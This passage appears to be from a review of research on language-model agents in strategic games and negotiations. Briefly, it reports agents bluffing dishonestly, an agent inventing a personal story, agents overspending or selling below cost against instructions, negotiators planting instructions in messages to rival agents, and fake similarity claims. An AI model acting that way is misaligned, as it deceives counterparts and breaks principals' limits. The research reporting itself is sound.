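Four models played against opponents at ten levels of reasoning depth. In one version of the test, the model read a description of its opponent's depth. In the other, it could instead look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of the four models' scores, using the most consistent of the three kinds of record that Zhang and Sarkar tried.

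| Game | Correct with a description | Correct with past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score in every range in the middle column, because it tended to stop one step short against the deeper opponents. If answers one step off count as correct, it scores above 90% in all four games. When given the opponent's past moves instead of a description, it did better in two of the games.

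Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when models must infer the opponent's level. The drop is real, but part of it probably comes from how the test scores answers. In the game, two players divide 20 points, and each gets what they ask for if the requests total 20 or less. If the total is higher, the player who asked for less gets 80% of their request and the other gets nothing, or neither gets anything if the requests are equal. The test is scored as if a level-1 opponent always asks for 19, so only 18 counts as correct. But the researchers added random variation to the records, and by their formula this opponent asks for 19 only about 41% of the time, 18 about 24%, 17 about 14%, and almost always less than 17 otherwise.

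If the opponent keeps playing this way, 18 is a poor reply. It earns 14.4 when the opponent asks for 19 and almost never earns anything otherwise, so it averages about 5.9. A request of 15 earns only 12, but it succeeds against requests of 16, 17, 18 or 19 and averages about 10.5. A model that interpreted the record perfectly and gave the most profitable reply would score zero on this item.

The records are much less noisy in the game with requests from 50 to 70, where a level-1 opponent makes the same request about 96% of the time, and the models did well there. Even in that game, an apparent error can be sensible. At the deepest level, the test counts 50 as correct, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the level-0 default. By the same formula, the opponent at this level makes its usual request only about 76% of the time, so a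 request of 50 earns about 68 on average, while 70 earns 70 for certain. Negotiation experiments suggest that some agents hold accurate beliefs about a counterpart and fail to act on them, but these trials are not good evidence of that.

### Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player can do better than chance only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 15 bots in 300-round games. They compared the results with existing data on 411 people who had faced the same bots. The simpler bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the player's last one. The adaptive bots looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them.

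Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the simpler bots more often than people did. The models found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. No model or group of people could exploit the most complicated of these bots. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

To explain the difference, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves computer programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program that best fitted people kept three running counts, one for how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept nine, recording how often each move followed each previous one, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept 27. For example, a bot that repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors plays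 each move equally often, so a player who keeps only three counts can't detect the cycle, while one who keeps nine can detect it almost at once.

Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google during the study, treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. The program for people also tracked which of a player's own moves had worked well after each combination of moves. A player could use this record to exploit a pattern without predicting the opponent's moves, so the three counts don't mean that people overlooked everything else.

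None of the programs accounted for an opponent that was also studying the player, and win rates were generally lower against the adaptive bots. In terms of the definition of strategic awareness, the models could predict how a counterpart would act but showed little sign of predicting how it would respond. The models also had 300 rounds to learn, whereas an agent buying cartons may see half a dozen offers before it has to decide.

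Whether models or people look better depends on the bot they play. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six older models against two bots. The first bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its own last move. Against this bot, models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost, and people won 2.0 more. The second bot repeated its move after a loss and changed it after a win. People finished 6.4 rounds ahead of this bot, but models finished 6.4 behind, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, finished 20 behind.

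If that second bot follows its rule strictly, it is very easy to beat. A player that wins once with paper can win again with paper, because the bot will stick with rock. An agent that expects losers to change their move, as people often do, would miss this chance to repeat its winning move.

### A contest that people won

In the Colonel Blotto game, players divide a limited budget among several contests at once. Dagaev and colleagues ran a version in which two candidates each spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each entrant submitted one plan in advance, and every plan played every other plan once.

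In the last of three tournaments, 207 plans from people competed against 207 plans from 26 models. People took all top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models. The models' plans were also more predictable. Of the trip counts they assigned to states, 43% ended in 1, probably because 11 trips per state is close to an even split.

The two studies compare different groups, so this result does not necessarily contradict the rock-paper-scissors result. Wang and colleagues' finding is about strong models and the average person. The Blotto study compared the top ten of about 200 people with models ranging from GPT-5 to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

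Each of the 414 plans played 413 matches, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so 85,491 points were available. Subtracting the models' points from this total leaves people with an average of about 238. In the published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans averaged 294, Grok 4's 291, GPT-5's 277 and o3's 268. These four models, the best tested, therefore scored higher than the average person, although the best person scored 357. Wang and colleagues similarly expect that expert players would model opponents better than the average person does in rock-paper-scissors.

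The human victory doesn't show that people are good at telling opponents apart either. People could submit a new plan for each tournament, but they barely changed their plans when AI models joined the field. They may not have needed to, because an entrant with a good enough plan could largely ignore who else was playing, much as each steel buyer gains from joining the pooled order whatever the other does. The most successful kind of plan put more than 11 trips into each of five states and a few into each of the other four. It beats an even split by five states to four, and among people's entries it did well in all three tournaments.

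### Recognising an agent that thinks alike

An agent may meet a copy of itself, which could help it cooperate. In the last version of the steel example, buying alone was better for each agent whatever the other did, although both firms would have gained more from the pooled order. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Let *q* be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice. An agent that joins gains 4 if the other joins too and nothing otherwise, or 4*q* on average. An agent that buys alone gains 1 if the other also buys alone and 5 if the other joins, or *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q* on average. Joining is better if *q* is above 5/8. An agent facing an exact copy of itself, with the same instructions and information, might expect *q* to be close to 1 and join.

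The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. On one view, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. On another, it should take the similar agent's choice as given, in which case buying alone is still better.

On this reasoning, the other agent's identity matters only as a clue to how likely it is to choose alike. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, on the programme of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in strategic games and found that the models behave this way. Models appeared to recognise and favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own. The apparent self-recognition was an inference about similar behaviour.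 This is another reason to be careful with Kim's phrase "like you", which may suggest similar behaviour as much as shared identity.

Models differ in how they use information about the other player's similarity to them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma ten times at each score. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, completing the switch by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any score, often on the grounds that it could not control the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten games, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

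The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. In a further experiment, the researchers told five of them that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a player will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally ignored these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and explanations, they often rated it much higher than the actual agreement between the two models' answers.

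This could be a problem for deployed agents, because a counterpart can lie about what it is. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate agents with made-up similarity scores. A supplier's agent might claim to run on the same model as the purchasing agent to get easier terms. Even a true claim would prove little, because the two agents have different instructions and their principals want opposite things on price.

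## Whether knowing the other side improves a negotiation between AI agents

An agent that has worked out who it faces still has to use that knowledge. Negotiation experiments can test this step separately, because a researcher can give an agent a list of what the other side wants and see whether the deal improves. The two sides' joint gain matters as well as the informed agent's own gain, because only a larger joint gain means better coordination.

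### Why several terms leave room for both sides to gain

Suppose the manufacturer and the carton supplier have agreed on a price but not on delivery time or contract length. Delivery in two days instead of ten would save the manufacturer €6,000 a year and cost the supplier €2,000. A three-year contract instead of a one-year one would be worth €5,000 a year to the supplier and cost the manufacturer €1,000 in lost flexibility. A halfway compromise on either term would halve both its benefit and its cost.

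| Delivery | Contract | Manufacturer gains | Supplier gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 year | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 6 days | 2 years | €2,500 | €1,500 | €4,000 |
| 2 days | 1 year | €6,000 | −€2,000 | €4,000 |
| 10 days | 3 years | −€1,000 | €5,000 | €4,000 |
| 2 days | 3 years | €5,000 | €3,000 | €8,000 |

Both firms do better with the deal in the last row, where each gives way on the term it cares about less, than by meeting halfway on both terms. The halfway compromise is therefore a coordination failure, even though it looks fair and both firms agreed to it. Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off, and the compromise fails that test.

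A purchasing agent that knows the supplier's figures can immediately propose the last row, which doubles the joint gain compared with the compromise. It can also demand a price cut worth €2,900 a year on top, because the supplier would still come out €100 ahead. The price cut only moves money from the supplier to the buyer.

### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues had a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate a car sale with ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For each negotiation, the researchers drew new private weights for both agents. An agent's score for a deal was the weighted sum of the terms. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but they might agree or disagree about whether the vehicle should be a truck. The researchers rescaled the scores so that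 0 was the point at which an agent should walk away and 1 was its ideal deal.

Each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract its instructions allowed, and the two sides' permitted ranges overlapped. For example, the buyer could pay $20,000 to $45,000, and the seller could accept $25,000 to $55,000. There was always a deal that was better for both sides than no deal, so every negotiation that broke down was a coordination failure.

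The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, which differed in whether neither agent, one agent or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The list came with advice to treat the other side's most important items as leverage, never give them away for free, and offer just enough for the other side to accept. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, a 2025 open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the researchers repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025. The table gives average scores for completed deals, followed by the share of negotiations that failed.

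| Who was informed | Qwen3: buyer | Qwen3: seller | Qwen3: failed | DeepSeek: buyer | DeepSeek: seller | DeepSeek: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the seller learned the other side's priorities, the Qwen3 buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, and it was almost the same with DeepSeek-R1, at 0.070. The seller's loss could be due to chance, because it is only about 1.7 standard errors with Qwen3 and shrinks to 0.016 with DeepSeek-R1. A safer reading is that telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer but not the seller.

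The rise in failed deals from 13% to 22% is also weakly supported. The failure rate barely changed with DeepSeek-R1, and in a second experiment Qwen3 without any information failed 5% of the time instead of 13%. The failures still matter for the other results, because the average scores exclude them. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, informing the seller changes the Qwen3 buyer's average from 0.57 to 0.56, so that buyer no longer gains. The DeepSeek-R1 buyer still gains, going from 0.57 to 0.64.

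### Better deals for the pair

In the same data, information looks more useful when the measure is how well the two agents coordinate. The researchers calculated how far each deal was from the nearest Pareto-efficient one. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the average distance fell by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3 and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1.

This benefit again applies only to completed deals. The researchers ran both conditions twice with each model, which gives four comparisons between two informed agents and two uninformed ones. With failures counted as 0, the informed pair's joint score is higher by 0.02 to 0.10 in three comparisons and lower by 0.03 in the fourth. Information probably helps a pair of agents find better deals, but it doesn't reliably help them reach an agreement.

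### What the informed agents did with the list

The informed agents took in the list they were given. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important items and the direction the other side preferred. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of an informed buyer's beliefs were correct. At the very start of one negotiation, a buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service. This was an easy test, because the agent only had to repeat what was in its prompt. The uninformed agents are a better test of inference, and they also did better than chance.

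To find out whether agents used these beliefs, the researchers took two measurements each time an agent changed its offer:

- **Concession** adds up the changes that move towards what the agent believes the other side wants.
- **Own gain** is the average change on the agent's own most important terms, with a plus sign if the change suits the agent and a minus sign if it doesn't.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants fast delivery and shortens the delivery time by a fifth of its permitted range, a concession of 0.2. If the same offer raises the price by 0.1 of its range and leaves the seller's other two top priorities unchanged, the seller's own gain, averaged over the three priorities, is 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.03. An agent that trades well should often concede and gain in the same offer. In the experiment, the own gain that accompanied a concession was usually near zero or negative. When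 only one side was informed, that side generally got the least in return for its concessions.

The measure underrates skilled negotiators that open with an extreme demand and concede slowly. Almost every offer they make moves against their own interests, so their own gain is negative even if they end up with an excellent deal. The final contracts are stronger evidence of weak trading. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the item. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not receive a noticeably higher price in return; the difference was less than $1,000.

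In 123 sedan sales, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. A pair that traded well would have set a low price when the buyer cared most about price and a high price when the seller did.

The instructions may explain some of this softness. They told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, and from the sixteenth turn they urged the agents to converge. Among Qwen3 agents, sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted while buyers held back, but DeepSeek-R1 agents were accommodating in both roles.

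As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues had agents write down what to give and ask for before each offer, but this may have made negotiations fail more often. Among informed Qwen3 agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a down payment of 15% in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller offered free accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each package was reasonable, but both agents wanted the other to give way on the trade-in value. Written plans don't prevent this, because the agents still have to notice the conflict and look for a different exchange.

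### Where knowledge gets lost between observation and action

On this evidence, the trouble lies somewhere between an agent's beliefs and its offers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for it inside the models, examining separately how a model's observations shape its beliefs and how its beliefs shape its actions. They tested three open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, in a repeated game with two possible moves, a simplified form of poker, and a party game in which one player hides that it doesn't know a secret word. None of these games is a negotiation, but unlike negotiations, they allow exact measurements.

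The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to measure an agent's beliefs without asking about them. The probe uses the network's internal activity just before the agent chooses a move to predict something hidden, such as how often the opponent plays A. The researchers also asked the agent the same question in words. In four of five tests the probe was more accurate than the agent's answer, so an agent may have picked up more about its counterpart than it reports.

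The first link weakened as the task became more complicated. When the larger models had to match an opponent's past moves to one of two known patterns, the probe identified the opponent more than 75% of the time. When each pattern also depended on whether the round was labelled red or blue, accuracy fell below 65%. As games went on, the models reacted less to new evidence. The probe easily read the opponent's first and latest moves but had more trouble with those in between. A negotiating agent with the same habit might miss a supplier's change of position halfway through the talks.

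To test the second link, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the belief the probe had read and compared it with the model's own play in the two-move game. The best response earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, the belief was accurate enough for the best response to achieve 96% of the possible improvement. The model's own play covered only 34% of the distance between random and perfect play.

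These figures overstate how often the models failed to use what they knew about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers from 0 to 10, so in about half of the games one move has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the other move in those games has misread or ignored the payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent. The 95% also includes gains of any size, however small. Some errors came from Llama's bias toward the letter A. It often gave the best move a probability above 90% when that move was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B.

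Writing the model's belief into its prompt reduced this preference but did not consistently raise its payoffs, just as the give-and-ask plan did not improve the car deals. Llama chose the best response most often, 94% of the time, in the version of the game whose prompt gave it the least information about the opponent's strategy. The versions differed in other ways too, so the extra information may not have caused the worse play in the others.

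Newer models did better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lost the preference for a letter and kept responding to new evidence for longer. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without such reasoning, would have done better by playing the best response to its own stated belief in only 8.5% of trials in the two-move game, but in 28.1% with three moves. The researchers did not make this comparison for the two reasoning models, so it's unclear whether the second link still fails in the strongest systems. Written reasoning isn't enough to fix negotiation, since the agents in the car sales also reasoned in writing before each offer.

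### Agents that buy from agents

When price is the only term, agents can more easily use what they know about the other side. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy from and sell to one another. Each buyer had a budget, each seller knew the wholesale cost, and both could see the list price. They used 50 products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and houses, with five budgets for each, and limited each negotiation to 30 rounds.

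Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then based its price on that budget, even when it exceeded the list price, and the buyer accepted, so the informed side clearly profited. Cosentino and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models exploited private information when bargaining over a single price. These cases may differ from the car sales because an agent can exploit a known budget in one move, by asking for that amount, but to exploit a list of priorities it has to connect several concessions and demands over many turns.

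Buyer agents could lose money without revealing anything. When their budget was at or above the list price, they tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as they could afford it. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger at the budget where they bargained hardest than at the one where they bargained least. A user who gives an agent a generous spending limit may therefore pay more for the same product.

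Several failures had little to do with understanding the counterpart. Some agents broke an instruction by overspending or selling below cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, overspent at a rate of 11.8% as a buyer and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, overspent at a rate of 2.7%. Weak buyers also kept demanding discounts after the seller had named its final price, until the rounds ran out. This happened most at low budgets. The lowest budget was below the seller's cost, so buyers with that budget wasted time but did not miss a deal.

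Differences between models mostly shifted money between buyer and seller. When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, the buyer got 6.1% off the list price. Compared with that baseline, weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' shortfall as lower earnings, but the figures are sale prices, so profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. The averages are in dollars, so expensive houses affect them far more than phones do. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyers, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points across sellers.

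Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions simple. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT that looked at what people could achieve by writing better instructions. The entrants' agents negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm agents reached deals more often, while dominant agents claimed a larger share of the value in the deals they completed. Some entrants also tried a tactic specific to machines, sending messages that contained instructions for the other agent to follow.

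### Training agents to hold out and to close

A negotiator has to hold out for good terms and also close the deal. Suppose the buyer's and seller's reservation values for a carton are 20 cents apart. An agent that holds out might win 14 of the 20 cents in half of its negotiations and nothing in the rest, for an average of 7 cents. One that gives way sooner might win 8 cents in 95% of its negotiations, for an average of 7.6 cents. Giving way sooner earns the agent's principal only 0.6 cents more on average, but it raises the two firms' combined gain from 10 cents to 19. Training an agent only for its own profit therefore does little to discourage failed deals.

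In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models that had not been trained for the task. The top model won the largest share of the available gains and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened far above cost, then lowered its price enough to reach a deal. The most accommodating model, as a buyer, won the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals.

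An agent can follow this strategy without knowing much about its counterpart beforehand. A seller that starts at €1.00 a carton and comes down 2 cents at a time may sell at €0.98 to an eager buyer and at €0.88 to a reluctant one. The buyer's responses gradually reveal how eager it is, so a good sequence of offers can partly replace a model of the counterpart, or build one during the negotiation.

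Even perfect strategists would miss some deals. Bergemann and colleagues point to a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which applies when each side keeps its reservation value private and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both sides can walk away and no outsider subsidises the trade, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal takes place.

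Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. Learning to imitate example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Practising against one fixed opponent reversed the drop in deals but lost some of the improvement in terms. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. They propose an explicit penalty for losses and a more varied set of opponents.

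Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, used a reward that does make this distinction. Their seller had one item and three possible buyers, each in a private conversation. In one of their examples it could send only seven messages in total and no more than three to any buyer, so it had to decide whose budget was worth exploring. If *P* is the sale price, *C* the seller's cost and *L* the list price, the seller earned:

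- (*P* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*) for a sale, up to a maximum of 1;
- 0 if it made no sale;
- −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost, or broke the rules on format.

In that example, the item was a pushchair accessory that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The three buyers had budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, but all opened with bids of around $10. The seller earns a reward of 0.44 for selling to the second buyer for its whole budget, and 1 for selling to the third at the list price. If a buyer's budget measures what the item is worth to it, the buyer and seller together gain $7.08 from a sale to the second buyer and $19.62 from a sale to the third.

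The seller, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, learned in three stages. At first it broke the rule against selling below cost in about a quarter of its negotiations, but it almost stopped within 12 training updates. By the thirtieth update it was closing 62% of its negotiations, up from 46%, but at prices close to cost and with little regard for which buyer had the most money. Over the next 42 updates, its share of the possible profit on completed deals rose to 68%, and the share of sales that went to the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%. It learned to ask for the list price early, see how different buyers responded, and spend its remaining messages on the most promising one. The trained seller earned more than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6, neither of which had this training. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models tend to fix on the highest early bid instead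 of exploring.

This is good evidence that training can teach an agent to learn about its counterparts and act on what it learns. It doesn't show that training would fix the problems in the car sales, because both training studies covered only bargaining over price. Cosentino and colleagues recommend rewarding the result of a whole negotiation, as Liu and colleagues did, but an agent could learn to find the richest buyer and still be bad at trading fast delivery for a long contract.

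Adding feedback to a model's prompt takes fewer resources than changing the model itself. In work by Oh and colleagues (2025), feedback based on utility helped models anticipate what their opponents would do. Bergemann and colleagues, who cite this work, think the benefit of such methods is limited by how well the underlying model can reason strategically.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Training against a few opponents can teach an agent facts about those opponents instead of a general skill. In Liu and colleagues' training market, exactly one of the three buyers could always afford the list price, so a seller that insisted on that price always had a buyer who could pay it. In a market where every buyer is poorer, the same habit could lose the sale.

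Liu and colleagues report that their seller's strategies carried over well to buyers with different negotiating styles and budgets. The products in their main tests were also new to the seller. Bergemann and colleagues report that their first stage of training made the models' performance more even across cheap and expensive items, and that this evenness persisted against opponents they had not met in training. They take this as a sign that the models learned to adjust their offers to an item's value instead of memorising prices. But an agent can perform evenly across prices and still win less against a new opponent, so this is weaker evidence that the gains from training carry over to new opponents.

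An opponent that adapts would be a harder test. The buyers in Liu and colleagues' training had also learned to bargain, but the buyer model stayed fixed while the seller improved. If buyers kept learning too, rich buyers would have a reason to respond like poor ones, and the seller would learn less from its early questions.

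## Agents that negotiate with people or on their behalf

A salesperson is much harder for a purchasing agent to predict than a program that lowers its price by 2 cents every round. Suppose she turns down €0.82 a carton. Her company's minimum may be higher than that, or she may find the offer insulting and refuse it even though it would earn her company 2 cents a carton. She may be bluffing. She may care more about signing before the end of the quarter than about the price, without ever mentioning it. Her manager may have changed his mind. She may not even want a deal, and just be curious what the agent will tolerate. Each possibility calls for a different reply, but the agent can't tell from her refusal alone which one is true.

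Simulated suppliers give agents little practice with this. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had language models run a business for a simulated year and buy from suppliers, each programmed to behave in one of six ways. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and the agent was the one that refused in 72 of those. On a scale where accepting the opening quote scores 0.50, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81. Scores varied four times as much between models as between types of supplier, so the supplier's type made little difference on average.

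Some research has tested bluffing between language models. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents with more information were systematically dishonest and their less informed counterparts were mildly credulous, but the dishonesty did not produce better deals. Training the models to earn more from bargaining still made them deceptive. An experienced human bluffer may profit more from an agent's credulity than another model does.

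An agent that negotiates for someone has to understand that person as well as the counterpart. If the purchasing agent misreads the salesperson, it may overpay or lose the deal, and if it misreads the manufacturer it is buying for, it may get an excellent price on the wrong cartons. Negotiating skill doesn't prevent the second mistake and can make it more expensive, because a good negotiator is more likely to close the deal.

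### Equal totals from different trades

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how people, language models and a purpose-built statistical program play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player gets their own random value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for each of the other colours, and sees only their own values. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70 of value. Each player proposes three swaps, which the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

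The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both in versions from May 2024 that were already old by 2025 standards. They started from the same positions as 216 people who had played for real money. The statistical program, a Bayesian agent, keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. Every acceptance or refusal rules some of them out, and the agent proposes the swap with the highest expected profit. The table covers the version with three colours, and its last two columns describe swaps that another player accepted.

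| Players | Share of the possible gain | Chips given per chip received (median) | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.0 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.6 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.5 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.9 | $3.17 |

The difference in total gains between people and GPT-4o is well within the range of chance. People typically offered as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o typically gave eight chips for five and kept little of the gain for itself. Giving the gain away didn't lower its group's total, because the total counts both sides' gains.

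Suppose the groups met and every swap created $2. When proposing a swap, a person keeps $1 of that and an agent keeps $0.40. Each player proposes once.

| Pair | First player gains | Second player gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Two agents | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| A person and an agent | $2.60 | $1.40 | $4.00 |

When agents trade with each other, they get back in one swap what they gave away in another, but they don't get it back when they trade with a person. Neither the total gains nor a test of agents alone would reveal this loss. Qian and colleagues did not pair agents with people, so its actual size is unknown. They expect that people who notice an agent concedes easily may bargain harder, which would increase the loss.

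The Bayesian agents might also do worse against people. They assume that a player will accept any swap that is even slightly profitable for that player. If a person refuses a profitable swap because it seems unfair, the agent wrongly concludes that the swap would have cost that person money, and it bases its next proposal on that mistake.

Some of GPT-4o's generosity may have come from arithmetic errors. It was instructed never to propose a swap that would lose it money, but it sometimes did. People saw on screen what each proposal would be worth to them before they sent it, whereas the published instructions for the models' proposals include no such figure. Qian and colleagues suggest other causes, including training on cooperative conversations. Not every model was this generous. About 90% of the proposals from two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered one chip for one chip.

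The swaps people made may also have been less fair than they looked. Trading ten chips for ten can earn one player $5 and the other 20 cents. Players couldn't see what the chips were worth to each other, so the only fairness they could check was whether the numbers were equal.

### What an agent doesn't know about its own principal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents represented both buyers and sellers in a market for real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, with a budget of $100 each, let Claude agents sell their belongings to colleagues and buy things on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what style. Nobody could intervene after that. The agents listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

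The employees later rated the deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was about 4, the midpoint. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average 4, but the employees said they were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

One agent judged its principal's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which made the purchase pointless. A better model of the seller would not have helped, but asking the principal would have. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the principal doesn't want the item, multiplied by its price, is more than he would pay to avoid the interruption. With a 10% chance of an unwanted purchase, asking saves an average of $6 on a $60 item that he can't return, but only 30 cents on a $3 bag of ping-pong balls.

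Agents can also invent facts about their principals. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human online. This invention did no harm, but a sales agent that made up a warranty could leave its principal with an angry customer or a legal claim.

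Even clear instructions may not have the effect the principal intends. Some employees wanted their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Those who told their agents to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell, and did not pay significantly less when they bought. Their items did sell for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices.

With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its findings and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. According to Qian and colleagues, results in that study varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Instructions also made a difference in the MIT-run competition between agents, where opponents routinely walked away from one agent whose instructions said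 that only winning mattered, PYMNTS reports.

A principal can also misstate how long it can wait. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and price of a supply order. They distinguish a firm's real cost of delay from the cost stated in its agent's instructions. The stated costs had the strongest influence on how the two sides split the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design explained.

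A firm might therefore gain by telling its agent to be more patient than the firm really is. But in the experiment each agent knew how patient the other side was, while a salesperson has no reason to believe a buyer who claims to be in no hurry. A user can also overstate their patience by accident. If they write "no rush" to be polite but need the cartons by Friday, the agent may hold out for a better price and miss the deadline.

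### When one side has a stronger model

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

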